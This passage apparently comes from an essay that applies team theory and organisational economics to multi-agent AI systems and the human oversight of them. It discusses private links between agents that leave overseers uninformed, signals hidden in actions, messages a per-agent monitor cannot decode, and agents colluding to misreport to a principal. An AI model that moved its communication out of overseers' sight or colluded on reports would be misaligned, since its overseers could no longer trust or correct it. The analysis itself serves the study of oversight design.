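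Suppose the agents can share their observations through written reports that anyone can read, at a cost of 0.2, or through a direct link that only they can read, at a cost of 0.02. Both channels are perfectly accurate. The total cost is about 0.87 with reports and about 0.69 with the link, so the team will use the link. If the overseer otherwise sees only the total, the remaining uncertainty about x1 rises from 0 to 1/2, even though the agents have hidden nothing. The reports were worth writing only because the agents needed them to share observations, and the link does that at a lower cost.

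The link weakens oversight when the reports had been worth writing only because they helped the agents coordinate. But if reports had cost 0.5, the agents would never have written any, and the link would have improved their decisions without taking any information from the overseer.

To keep the reports, the firm has to include the overseer's knowledge in the payoff. Let λ be the value to the firm of reducing the overseer's uncertainty about x1 by one unit, and let h be the cost of having a person read the reports. Reports are then worth λ/2 − h to the overseer, and the firm should insist on them if this is more than the 0.18 that the link would save. If developers reward the agents only for good budgets, the agents will act as if λ were zero and use the link, however much the firm values knowing about x1.

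The same calculation shows why easier communication between agents doesn't solve the overseer's problem. The agents share their observations if doing so is worth more to them than the resources they use to send and process the messages. A person reads a report if λ/2 is greater than h. This second condition doesn't depend on the agents' resources, so reducing those to zero would not make it worthwhile for a person to read more.

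Agents send more messages when sending is cheaper. When sharing costs 1/3, they share only if k is above 1. At a cost of 1/10 they share if k is above 1/3, and at 1/100 if it is above about 0.08. In a firm with 1,000 such pairs of budgets and k spread evenly between 0 and 2, lowering the cost from 1/3 to 1/100 would raise the number of exchanges from 500 to about 960. An overseer who needs two minutes to read each exchange would need 32 hours to read them all, instead of 17. The additional exchanges would have the lowest k, meaning they concern the plants that least need to coordinate, so the exchanges that matter most would be harder to find.

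One remedy that seems to take little effort is for the firm to publish both budgets separately, so that the overseer can work backwards to each plant's need, but this requires knowing the rules the agents follow. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a team as a group in which a central authority specifies what messages each member sends and what it does with the information it has, so the authority knows the rules. Nobody writes down the rules by which a language model turns its information into decisions, and a small error about them can mislead the overseer. For example, if the agents behave as though k were 3, they choose budgets of about 0.86 and 0.64 in the case above. An overseer who believes that k is 1 would put the first plant's need at 1.07, when it is really 1.5.

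Many decisions also reveal less than a budget does. An agent that buys a pump whenever the risk of failure is above 20 per cent makes the same purchase at 21 per cent as at 95 per cent, so a manager who sees the order and knows the rule can tell only that the risk was above 20 per cent.

### Messages made for their receivers

So far the agents' messages have contained everything they observed. Efficient teams usually send less, ideally only what the receiver needs for its decision. Marschak (2006) points out in *Organization Structure* that collecting everybody's information in one place would be wasteful because much of it would not be needed. (This is Thomas Marschak, not the co-author of the 1972 book.)

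Groves and Radner showed how short such a message can be. In their model, a resource manager divides a scarce material among several enterprises, each with private information about its own production. The manager announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the quantity it would want at that price. After this single exchange, expected output is as high as if every enterprise had sent the manager a complete description of its production. With many enterprises, it is nearly as high as if everyone knew everything. The result depends on quadratic production functions, though Groves and Radner also mention approximate versions for other cases.

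An enterprise replies with a single number that combines two private facts, how productive the material is and which technique the enterprise chose. The resource manager doesn't need to separate them. But an auditor can't tell from the number why one factory asked for so much steel, even though the number is easy to read, because that would require separating the two facts.

Salahshour (2026), in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*, studied learning systems that have to share a very narrow channel. In one test, one classifier saw the top half of a handwritten digit and another saw the bottom half. Each sent a two-bit message, with four possible values, to a receiver that had to name the digit. When Salahshour designed the two codes together, the receiver was right 18 to 23 percentage points more often, on average, than when each code was the best one for a sender working alone.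 Codes designed separately did worse because they tended to draw the same distinctions. A simple convention, with the digits arranged in a grid and one sender giving the row and the other the column, achieved roughly half of the gain.

Someone who intercepts only the row is left with up to four possible digits. The codes that serve the receiver best are thus hard to interpret one message at a time, though anyone who has both messages and knows the convention can read them easily. Salahshour also constructed an extreme case in which two senders see the same clue, which is sometimes wrong, and each has a private random bit. The two bits match when the clue is right and differ when it is wrong. One sender combines its bit with the clue and sends the result, and the other sends its own bit. The receiver can always work out the right answer from the two messages, but a monitor that checked each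 agent separately would learn nothing about it, because either message alone is as uninformative as a coin toss.

That case requires an unusual relationship between the private bits, which may be rare in real tasks. A second sender often brought little or no benefit. When the task was to classify encyclopaedia abstracts and each sender read half of the words, two senders never beat a single sender with the same total number of bits by more than 0.58 points.

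### Actions that work as messages

Radner's theorem covers what *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) calls static teams, in which each member's information depends only on outside events and not on what the other members do. But often one agent acts first and another sees the result. Suppose agent 2 sees the first plant's budget before setting its own. Agent 1 should then choose a1 = 2x1/3 instead of x1/2, because it can count on agent 2 to adjust. With k = 1, the expected loss falls from 1 to 5/6, the same as if agent 1 had sent agent 2 a free message, but there is no message to log.

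The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how far this can go. In his problem, two controllers try to bring a number as close to zero as they can. The first sees the number exactly but is penalized for changing it. The second can change it without penalty but sees only a blurred version. Witsenhausen found that nonlinear rules can do better than any linear one, even though the penalties are quadratic and the random quantities are normally distributed, which would seem to make linear rules the natural choice, as they are for the two budgets. For example, the first controller can signal to the second by moving the number to one of two values that are far apart. The second can then tell which value it is despite the blur, and cancel it almost exactly.

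An agent that places orders could do something similar by ordering eleven gaskets when a job is urgent and ten when it isn't. Witsenhausen's result doesn't imply that language models will discover such codes, since somebody has to choose the two rules together, but it does mean that closing a message channel doesn't necessarily stop agents from communicating, even when they aren't trying to evade anyone. Closing the channel may even encourage signalling through actions, because agents whose messages are difficult to send or restricted gain more from putting the information into the order itself than agents that can easily write "urgent".

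### What messages lose, and when to ask a person

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies team theory to language models. It models a team of agents as a network of stages that pass messages forward until the last one acts. It proves that if no stage brings in new information from outside, the team's expected loss can't be lower than that of one ideal decision maker who sees everything the team sees. This is because the ideal decision maker could do anything the team does with that information, including making random choices.

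The bound matters because many teams consist of copies of one model that read the same documents under different job titles. A "critic" gives the team new information if it runs a test, but not if it only rereads the planner's notes. However, the bound compares teams with an ideal, and no real model uses a long document perfectly, so a second reading may help in practice. The bound also doesn't cover teams that find new information, such as Anthropic's swarm, whose agents chose where to look for security flaws.

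Ao and colleagues also measure how much information a message loses. Let Y be the right answer, H what the sender knows, and M the message. If a standard logarithmic score measures how good the receiver's probabilities are, the loss is I(Y; H | M), the amount H could still reveal about Y to someone who has read M. When agents pass messages down a chain, the losses from each step add up.

The arithmetic is easier with another common score, the Brier score. Suppose the maintenance agent writes "the pump may fail soon" both when it thinks the probability is 90 per cent and when it thinks it is 50 per cent, and that the two cases are equally common. A reader who knows this will settle on 70 per cent. In either case, the reader's probabilities of failure and survival each differ from the sender's by 0.2, so the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The loss depends on how far the reader's beliefs end up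 from the sender's, not on the number of words in the message.

How much information a message loses also depends on the question it is used to answer. A message can keep everything relevant to whether to buy the pump but omit most of the evidence about whether maintenance had neglected the old one. Similarly, a summary for managers, however easily an agent can write it, can't contain more information about any question than the records it came from, and the person who chose the question it was written to answer decided what it would keep.

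Ao and colleagues derive a threshold rule for human review. The system should act by itself if the expected loss from its best action is no greater than the expected loss from review, which includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and any mistakes the reviewer makes. Otherwise it should ask for review. Suppose ordering the wrong pump costs the firm $20,000 and review costs $200 in total. At a 3 per cent risk of error, the expected loss is $600, so a person should check the order. At 0.5 per cent, it is $100, so the agent should go ahead. Ao and colleagues argue that a long discussion or disagreement among the agents is not enough to justify review, because neither measures the risk that remains at the end.

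This rule partly supports the checkpoint claim. Better communication between agents reduces the risk in their decisions, so if review takes as much effort as before, fewer decisions will pass the threshold for review. People will then approve fewer decisions, and by this measure the firm is right to allow that. But the measure counts only how review improves the decision at hand, and leaves out what managers learn from ordinary cases, which may be how they learn to recognise unusual ones. The rule also depends on the agents' estimates of their own risk. If an agent is confident and wrong, its decision goes through without review, and a manager who sees only the doubtful cases never learns of the mistake.

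Ao and colleagues tested the theory on 200 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam for language models. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, answered 90.7 per cent correctly when given the questions directly. Copies of the model then passed each question along in prose, with only the first agent seeing the original. Accuracy fell to 41.2 per cent with two agents, 43.5 per cent with three and 22.5 per cent with five, which is slightly worse than guessing among four options. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 89.9 to 37.0 per cent with three agents.

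The design made large losses likely. In the chain of three, the researchers told the first agent to analyse the question without answering it, and they hid the question from the agent that had to answer, which no sensible firm would do. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well typical teams perform, but they do show how much information can be lost from fluent, readable prose.

The format of the message made a big difference. On 50 of the questions, three agents that relayed prose got 58.1 per cent right, and three that relayed only their probabilities for answers A to D got 75.2 per cent. A person can read four probabilities faster than three paragraphs, so a more efficient message isn't necessarily harder to read. The probabilities are also better for predicting what the agents will answer, but they leave out the agents' reasons, which only the prose might have explained.

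Information helped only when the model lacked it. Access to Wikipedia didn't raise accuracy above the 90.7 per cent the model reached without it. On questions about 200 invented entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent.

### How far real teams fall short

If communication were free and agents used it perfectly, spreading facts among them would not affect their decisions, because they could pool everything first. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how far current models are from this ideal. They took legal, financial, medical and software problems from 12 collections of real material. For each problem, they looked for a minimal set of facts, meaning one that settled the answer but would not if any single fact were missing. One tax problem, for instance, depends on a payment of $5,012 to a worker called George.

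Eight models then attempted the problems under three conditions. In the first, a single agent received all the facts. In the second, each fact went to a different agent, and a coordinator questioned the agents one at a time before deciding. In the third, the agents received excerpts from the source documents and had to find the facts themselves. The average success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower in the second condition than in the first, and another 19.9 points lower in the third. The first gap resembles Anthropic's finding that groups of agents often overlook facts that only one member has. The second gap shows that a fact can fail to reach the decision maker because the agent that has it doesn't recognise its importance.

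On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit on GPT-5.5's messages from 32 to 128 tokens increased its success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. For these problems, at least, the useful content fitted into about a hundred words, which a person could easily read. Narrow questions also caused trouble when one agent held nearly all the facts. The coordinator tended to ask about only some of them, and the agent answered only what it was asked. An overseer could easily make the same mistake when questioning an agent.

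The results departed most clearly from the theory when agents sent messages that made the team's decisions worse. On 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave some agents source documents that contained none of the decisive facts. These agents wrote messages anyway, and the team succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then deleted those messages, left all the others as they were, and had the model decide again. Success rose to 68.9 per cent. An ideal team would have ignored the surplus messages, but these models couldn't. Park and colleagues could not tell whether the length of the discussion or its misleading content caused the failures. Busy managers are probably prone to the same problem. The finding also gives firms a reason besides oversight to limit agents' messages, since a shorter discussion may produce better decisions.

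Agents may get better at this with training. Park and colleagues trained a small open model on financial problems and rewarded it only for the quality of the final decision. On new problems with four agents, its score rose from 25.5 to 40.8 per cent, and the share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 per cent. But the proportion of decisive facts that the agents mentioned did not clearly increase. The reward gave no weight to whether an outsider could follow the discussion, so λ was zero here, as in the budget example. The agents still wrote in ordinary language, and the experiment wasn't designed to show whether longer training would change that.

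All of this assumes that the agents want the same thing. Groves and Radner deliberately left incentives aside, and Park and colleagues gave every agent in a team the same payoff. In the budget example, a written report reveals x1 because agent 1 shares the team's goal and so has no reason to lie about it. Ui notes that when goals differ, more information can leave a group worse off. An agent that wanted a larger budget for its own plant could also exaggerate x1, leaving the overseer with a report that was easy to read but wrong.

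## Why do organisations have hierarchies and reports, and would cheap communication remove them?

Team theory takes the members of a team as given, so it can't explain why firms employ managers. A plant manager usually starts with no first-hand knowledge of the pump, and the people who have that knowledge must spend time reporting it. If passing on information were all that mattered, hiring such a manager would only increase the amount of communication needed, as Van Zandt and Radner point out in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1996). Yet Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, estimated that more than a third, and perhaps half, of employees in US firms process information or support people who do.

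In the information-processing view of organisations, managers exist because one person can take in and think about only so much in a given time. A hierarchy divides up the reading and thinking, and reports carry the results from one part to the next. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) sorts economic models by the cognitive demand each includes, such as the time it takes to process a message or the effort of acquiring knowledge. Making messages between AI agents easier to send will remove a hierarchy only if the difficulty of sending them was the reason for having it.

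### What a firm can do about uncertainty

The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith (1974) argued that the less a firm knows about a task in advance, the more information its decision makers have to process while the task is under way. If a factory's pumps always failed on schedule, the factory could write a rule for replacing them. Employees refer cases that the rules don't cover to a manager. With enough uncertainty, these exceptions overload the managers, and the firm has to either reduce the amount of information it needs to process or increase its capacity to process it. Galbraith described two ways to do each, which the table applies to the factory.

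| Response | At the factory | What the person at the top sees |
|---|---|---|
| Slack resources | Keep a spare pump in the storeroom | The cost of the stock, but no discussion, since nobody needed one |
| Self-contained tasks | Give each plant its own buyer and budget | Each plant's spending, but few of the reasons for it |
| Vertical information systems | Send all failure estimates to head office | Much more detail, if anyone there reads it |
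| Lateral relations | Let maintenance and finance settle purchases directly | The order, unless one of them also reports the reasons |

Agents make both vertical systems and lateral relations easier to run, but the two have opposite effects on oversight. A firm could use agents to give head office more complete information than it has ever had, or to let departments settle everything without telling head office. The theory doesn't predict which the firm will choose. If the firm only wants pumps replaced on time, direct contact between the departments is probably enough.

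Cheap coordination also reduces the need for the other two responses, spare resources and self-contained divisions, which can incidentally help an overseer. A spare pump in the storeroom gives a manager time to question an order for another one. If the firm's agents instead order each pump just before the old one fails, the firm saves the cost of the spare, but the manager has only hours to object. The economist Jacques Crémer showed in 1980, as Garicano and Prat explain, that a firm should group its units so that transfers between divisions are as predictable as possible. An auditor can then easily spot an unusual transfer. If agents can renegotiate transfers every hour at almost no cost, the firm has less reason to keep them predictable.

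Easier communication wouldn't remove the need for some meetings. Daft and Lengel (1986) added to Galbraith's account that organisations have to deal with ambiguity as well as missing information. People may disagree about what the question is, and more data won't settle that. For example, people meeting to choose a pump may end up discussing whether to buy one at all, because someone from finance asks whether a repair would do. Agents might not notice this kind of ambiguity, in which case they would answer one version of the question and nobody would hear about the other.

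### Adding 1,000 numbers

Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) represented managers as processors of limited capacity and worked out which networks of them are efficient. A network is efficient if reaching its answer sooner would take more processors. The standard task is adding numbers, such as the sales figures from a firm's shops. The results also apply to other tasks in which partial answers can be combined in any grouping, such as finding the lowest of 1,000 quotes.

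Cukrowski (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*, gives a plain account of the model. A processor takes one step to read a number and add it to its running total. It can send that total to any other processor in no time at all. One processor therefore needs 1,000 steps to add 1,000 numbers. With 100 processors, the work goes as follows:

1. Each processor adds 10 of the numbers, which takes 10 steps.
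2. Half of the processors send their totals to the other half, which add them to their own. This takes one step and leaves 50 totals.
3. The remaining processors repeat this, which leaves 25 totals, then 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1.

The merging takes 7 steps, so the whole job takes 17. In general, P processors that share N numbers equally need N/P + log₂P steps, with the logarithm rounded up. With 500 processors the job takes 11 steps, the fewest possible with any number of processors. For a million numbers, the minimum is 21 steps. Radner called this limit the "iron law of delay".

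Sending messages is already free in this model, and the efficient network is still a hierarchy because each processor needs a step to read each number. Making messages easier to send would therefore change nothing. Radner thought real offices were similar. In 1996, when email was new to many of them, he observed that it was much easier and cheaper to send and receive memos than to process them.

The processor at the top reads little of the original data. In Cukrowski's illustration, 8 processors add 40 numbers in 8 steps. The top processor reads 5 of the numbers and then receives three totals, which cover 5, 10 and 20 numbers. An overseer there could check an eighth of the data directly but would have to trust the totals for the rest. If the numbers were shops' sales, and one in the group of 20 was overstated by $10,000 while another was understated by the same amount, the errors would cancel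 out in the total and the overseer could not detect them.

These subtotals are the model's reports. Making them easier to send doesn't remove the need for them, because each one is an input to the next step, but faster reading can. An agent that reads 1,000 times as fast as a clerk can add all 1,000 numbers in the time the clerk takes to add one, so it needs no subordinates and nobody produces subtotals. An overseer who wants the figures for one region can still have them computed from the original data, if the firm has kept it, but no longer receives them routinely.

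Reports can also disappear if processors share a memory. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) describes a standard model from computer science in which every processor can read all the data and partial results. Communication then becomes trivial, any processor can do any step, and "the flow of information is not explicit". Agents that share a database are in much the same position. An overseer may be able to read all the partial results, but the organisation chart doesn't show which agents used them. To find that out, the firm has to log what each agent reads as well as what it writes.

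### Why layers can survive free communication

Adding numbers is a one-off job, whereas firms make decisions continually as conditions change. Van Zandt also modelled a firm that divides a resource among its shops in every period, assuming that communication is free. If the firm has 1,024 shops, a central office that makes all the allocations takes 14 periods to process their data, so each allocation relies on information 14 periods old. If the firm instead creates 32 divisions of 32 shops, the central office splits the resource among the divisions, and each division splits its share among its shops. The divisions can use information only 9 periods old, but the central office has to wait for their summaries, so its information is 18 periods old.

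The extra layer improves decisions about individual shops, which is a reason to have it even when messages take no effort or time. It also leaves the person at the top with older and less detailed information. The divisions still send reports, because the central office can't allocate anything without them, but these contain only totals for each division. The four extra periods hardly matter for agents that complete a period in a fraction of a second. They would matter if a person had to read and approve the summaries at any stage, and the firm would then have a reason to remove that person from the process.

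Delay can also make reports worthless. Van Zandt and Radner found that when conditions change very quickly, a manager may do better to read today's newspaper than to listen to a subordinate's summary of the past five days, because the summary takes up time that the manager could spend on current data. In one of their examples, a subordinate's report is always worth less than a fresh observation, so a single manager should make each decision even if additional managers cost nothing. Agents can write summaries in seconds, which makes the summaries more useful to other agents. But the agents' speed makes a summary less useful to a person who reads one a week, because the agents may have made and reversed many decisions since the earliest events it covers.

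### Who may talk to whom

In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) also assume that the receiver needs time to absorb what others send. People can absorb information faster if they specialise in one type of it, as an accountant does with invoices. A firm makes sense when specialising saves more time than communicating takes. They showed that efficient networks involve centralisation, and that people delegate tasks to subordinates only if they are overloaded.

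An agent that absorbs information quickly is less likely to be overloaded, so on this theory it should delegate less. Middle layers would shrink and more work would move to the centre. A model by John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom, which Garicano and Prat summarise, has a similar implication. In it, the best number of managers first rises with their ability and then falls, because managers who achieve little aren't worth their wages and a few very able ones can achieve nearly all the possible savings. If agents are already able enough for that number to be falling, better models will mean fewer managing agents, each making a larger share of the firm's decisions.

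Oversight depends heavily on whether a person or an agent is at the centre. Reports to the centre continue because the central decision maker needs the information. A person in that position would be well placed to oversee the firm but would soon be overloaded and have to delegate. If an agent takes the position instead, its subordinates will write reports to suit its reading speed, and a person who asks for copies will get far more than anyone can read, as the attention claim implies.

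An earlier version of the paper, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), treats the design of a firm as a decision about who may communicate with whom. Restricting access saves people from handling messages they don't need. It also means an auditor knows where to look. A hierarchy of 100 members, where everyone except the head has one superior, has 99 links to watch, compared with 4,950 if everyone may write to everyone else. If reading messages took little effort, the firm would lose its original reason for the restrictions and would have to keep them for the sake of oversight. The original reason still applies, though. Park and colleagues' agents made much better decisions once the researchers deleted messages from other agents that had nothing useful to contribute.

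### When asking is cheaper than knowing

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) explained hierarchies as a way to limit how much most workers have to learn. Production workers learn to solve the most common problems and refer harder or rarer ones to specialists. For example, a factory can then rely on one expert for rare pump failures instead of training everyone to fix them.

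Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour, solves 80 per cent of these problems and refers the rest to a manager, who spends 0.2 hours on each referral. Each worker then takes up 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 hours of the manager's time per hour, so the manager can serve 1/0.04 = 25 workers, a number called the span of control. If q is the share of problems that workers solve and h is the time each referral takes, the span is 1/((1 − q)h). When h falls to 0.02 hours, the span rises to 250.

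Faster referrals can make workers in the larger group more dependent on their manager, even though they share the manager with 249 others, because the firm can now also reconsider how much workers need to know. Suppose workers could solve only half of their problems without a certain training course, and the course prevents 0.3 referrals per worker per hour. This saves 0.06 hours of the manager's time when a referral takes 0.2 hours, but only 0.006 hours when it takes 0.02. If the course costs the equivalent of 0.03 hours of the manager's time for every hour worked, it is worth paying for in the first case but not in the second. So when referrals become faster, the firm cancels the course, and the workers refer half of their problems to the manager.

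Easier access to knowledge has the opposite effect. If a good manual or database lets workers solve 95 per cent of problems themselves, they rarely need to ask for help. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Workers solve | Time per referral | Span of control | Problems the manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 0.2 hours | 25 | 20% |
| Asking is cheaper | 80% | 0.02 hours | 250 | 20% |
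| Asking is cheaper and the firm cuts training | 50% | 0.02 hours | 100 | 50% |
| Knowledge is cheaper | 95% | 0.2 hours | 100 | 5% |

In both of the last two cases a manager has 100 subordinates, so the organisation charts would look the same. But the manager makes half of all decisions in one case and almost none in the other. Easier communication can therefore strengthen the top of a hierarchy while removing the layers beneath it. Economists have since looked for these opposite effects in manufacturing firms.

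The effect on workers' knowledge could weaken oversight. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) applied the idea to a whole economy in which people choose how much to learn. Less skilled workers in an organisation can ask for directions, so they learn less. If employees refer their hard problems to an agent, some of them may never learn enough to judge its answers, and firms normally recruit their overseers from these employees.

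Agents lower both costs, and the result depends on how a firm organises its agents. Decisions move up if many small models refer hard cases to one large model, and down if every agent runs on the large model, which falling prices make more affordable. When all the agents are copies of one model, none has more general knowledge than another, so Garicano's reason for a hierarchy disappears. The copies may still have read different files, and a hierarchy can arise for other reasons, as one did among OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

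The figure of 250 also assumes that the manager understands and decides problems faster, which faster messages alone can't achieve. Suppose a human manager spends 12 minutes on each referral, 2 exchanging messages and 10 understanding the problem. Making the exchange instantaneous raises the span only from 25 workers to 30. To serve 250, the manager would have to understand and decide each problem in 72 seconds. A firm that wanted the larger span would need an agent to make the decisions or prepare them for the manager, and a person who approves a prepared decision every 72 seconds may be doing little more than signing.

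An overseer at the top of Garicano's hierarchy sees only the problems that workers below couldn't solve. These referrals are useful checkpoints because a worker who can't solve a problem has to stop and ask, even if no rule requires it. Better communication keeps these checkpoints and may add more, but better knowledge removes them, often for good reason. The checkpoints also miss mistakes that an agent makes confidently, as does Ao and colleagues' threshold rule for review.

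### What happens at the edge of the firm

A firm can also buy a result from someone else instead of organising the activity itself. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need on markets. He answered that using a market is costly, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and draw up contracts. A firm avoids some of these costs by telling employees what to do, but managing them is costly too. The firm should therefore grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

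Thomas Malone, Joanne Yates and Robert Benjamin applied this reasoning to computers in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1987). Outside suppliers can often produce more cheaply because they specialise and compete, but dealing with them takes more coordination. Cheaper coordination should therefore favour markets. Suppose the factory's own workshop can repair a pump for $1,000 plus $100 of coordination, and a contractor can do it for $900 plus $300. The workshop costs $1,100 in total and the contractor $1,200. If both coordination costs fall by 80 per cent, the workshop's total is $1,020 and the contractor's is $960, so the factory should switch to the contractor.

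The prediction depends on the costs of coordinating inside and outside the firm falling by similar proportions. If agents cut the cost of coordinating with the workshop by 80 per cent but the cost of dealing with contractors by only 20 per cent, using the workshop would cost $1,020 in total and using contractors $1,140, so the firm would keep the work inside. Coase expected the telephone and telegraph to make firms larger by making it easier to manage people at a distance. Malone and colleagues also expected firms to keep making things that are hard to describe to an outsider or useful to only one customer.

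In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs by searching, negotiating and buying on people's behalf. They also expect new problems, such as congestion when agents can contact everyone at once. If they are right about the savings, much of the coordination now done inside firms could move to markets.

An agent may be able to get fifty quotes for a pump in a minute, but somebody still has to specify what the factory needs, check what the agents did and settle who pays for their mistakes. Specifying is hard because people often discover what they wanted only when the wrong thing arrives. These costs may be higher with a contractor, because the firm can inspect its own workshop's records but not the contractor's. If monitoring costs $50 for the workshop and $150 for the contractor, the totals after the 80 per cent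 reduction become $1,070 and $1,110, and the factory should keep its workshop. Monitoring may also become cheaper if models can do it well, so the shift to contractors could still happen, but more slowly or on a smaller scale.

When work moves to an outside contractor, the manager at the top of the firm sees a quote, a contract and an invoice. The mechanics' messages about the pump now belong to the contractor, and the manager has no right to read them unless the contract grants one. Contracts and invoices should still be needed even if communication becomes free, because the two businesses have different interests and need proof of what they agreed, and tax authorities require records of sales. But these documents usually give the terms of a deal without the reasons for it. A buyer that wants the reasons can require the contractor's agents to keep logs and hand them over, though the contractor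 will probably charge for this, and someone at the factory will have to read them.

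## What changes if the agents' aims differ from those of the people in charge?

The factory and its contractor sign a contract because they know their interests differ. Interests can also differ inside a firm, even when its AI agents aren't malicious. If developers reward a maintenance agent only for preventing breakdowns, it may recommend new pumps earlier than the firm would like. Economists study such cases in agency theory, where a principal, such as an owner or a manager, relies on someone who has different aims and often knows more. Team theory could treat messages as honest because it assumed that everyone shared a goal. When goals differ, subordinates who can easily communicate may agree on what to tell the manager.

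### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, top executives have the right to reject a division's projects but often approve whatever the division proposes.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. Some would do serious harm, so nobody chooses blindly. The manager learns the projects' values with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

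1. If the manager is informed, the manager picks the project that is best for the firm.
2. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a personal favourite. The manager approves it, because it is better than nothing on average and the manager can't name a better one.
3. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the manager is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is. If E is 0.6 and e is 0.9, the subordinate's choice prevails 36 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.9). If E falls to 0.1, it prevails 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The manager has the same right to decide in both cases, and an auditor who looked only at the signatures would see no difference.

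How much this harms the firm depends on how far the two sides' aims differ. Suppose the subordinate's favourite project earns the firm, on average, 80 per cent of what the best project would. When the manager's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the firm's expected profit falls from 89 to 75 per cent of the maximum. If the favourite earns only 30 per cent, the same drop in probability reduces expected profit from 71 to 34 per cent.

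Cheap coordination could make agents more likely to be informed, because they pool what they know, and the person in charge less likely to be, because that person can't keep up with their messages. Better-informed agents also give the person less reason to check. In the model, the manager's benefit from being slightly better informed is proportional to 1 − αe, where e is the probability that the subordinate is informed and α is the share of the maximum profit that the subordinate's preferred option earns. If α is 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this factor from 0.6 to 0.28. It would then be sensible for the manager to check less, even though the agents' aims are no closer to the firm's.

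Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a manager spends less time investigating when an opportunity is about to expire, and may approve a proposal without checking it if the subordinate's aims are close enough to the firm's. They also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate might submit a self-serving proposal late to avoid scrutiny. A manager would then have reason to look harder at last-minute requests.

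Subordinates may also prefer to keep the manager uninformed. Let e be the probability that the subordinate is informed, and β the share of the subordinate's maximum benefit that the manager's favourite project provides. In the basic model, the subordinate gains from making it easier for the manager to investigate only if β is greater than e, so better-informed subordinates have less reason to help. A subordinate who is informed 90 per cent of the time would help only if the manager's favourite project provided more than 90 per cent of the subordinate's maximum benefit.

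One compromise is to let the subordinate go ahead while the manager keeps the right to stop the project later. But stopping has a cost, so the manager will stop the project only if continuing would cost more. If returning a new pump costs $3,000, a manager who discovers that repairing the old one would have saved $2,000 will keep the new pump.

Aghion and Tirole also found an advantage in overloading managers. Subordinates who expect a manager to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so the best number of subordinates is always large enough to overload the manager. This advantage may be smaller with AI agents, because the prospect of rejection probably doesn't make them search less carefully. The argument also applies only to subordinates who are useful on average. If their proposals did more harm than good, an uninformed manager would reject every proposal.

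### When the inspector sides with the worker

A manager who can't check everything can employ a supervisor to do it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines what happens if the supervisor and the worker can make a secret deal. In one example, an inspector checks a sample of a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the firm can prevent secret deals, it can pay the inspector a fixed wage, so the inspector has no reason to lie.

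Suppose the firm deducts $50 from the worker's pay for each faulty piece, and the inspector finds four. If the inspector reports none, the worker saves $200 and can share it with the inspector, who loses nothing by lying. The firm could offer the inspector $60 for each fault reported, more than the worker would pay to hide it. But the worker and inspector together would then gain $10 from every faulty piece, so the worker would have a reason to make more of them.

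In Tirole's example, where the firm has no other evidence of quality, secret deals make the inspector worthless at any wage. The firm does better if it later sees a result that depends on quality, such as customer complaints, and can base the inspector's pay on it.

Tirole cites studies by the French sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that such alliances exist. At a public accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that getting information from the foremen about their shops was very hard. Tirole expects the hidden payments in such alliances to be mostly favours rather than money. Long relationships make favours easier to exchange, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Organisations may also rely on impersonal rules because they can't trust supervisors to use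 their own judgement.

Collusion is weaker when the colluders hide information from each other. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that a supervisor whose information nobody can verify is still valuable to the principal if the supervisor and the subordinate collude without each knowing everything the other knows. Copies of one model that share their KV caches would have little information hidden from each other, so latent communication could remove a weakness that limits collusion between people.

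### Agreeing on what to report

A principal can also ask several people the same question and compare their answers. Suppose two plants have pumps of the same age, whose condition matches nine times out of ten. Each plant's agent reports whether its pump is worn out, and getting a new pump it doesn't need is worth $1,000 to an agent. The firm fines an agent $2,000 if it reports wear and the other doesn't. If both report wear, the firm pays each $222 to make up for the fines that honest agents with worn pumps will occasionally pay.

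An agent that lies alone loses about $780 on average, because the other agent will probably contradict it. But if the agents can agree beforehand to report wear whether or not the pumps are worn, neither pays a fine. When neither pump is worn, each gains $1,222, so the firm's method for detecting lies now rewards them for lying together.

Economists had often assumed that subordinates wouldn't collude on what to report. One justification, as *Collusion under asymmetric information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) points out, is that subordinates find it very hard to communicate with each other. AI agents can exchange messages in seconds, so a firm that compares their reports needs some other reason to believe that they haven't colluded.

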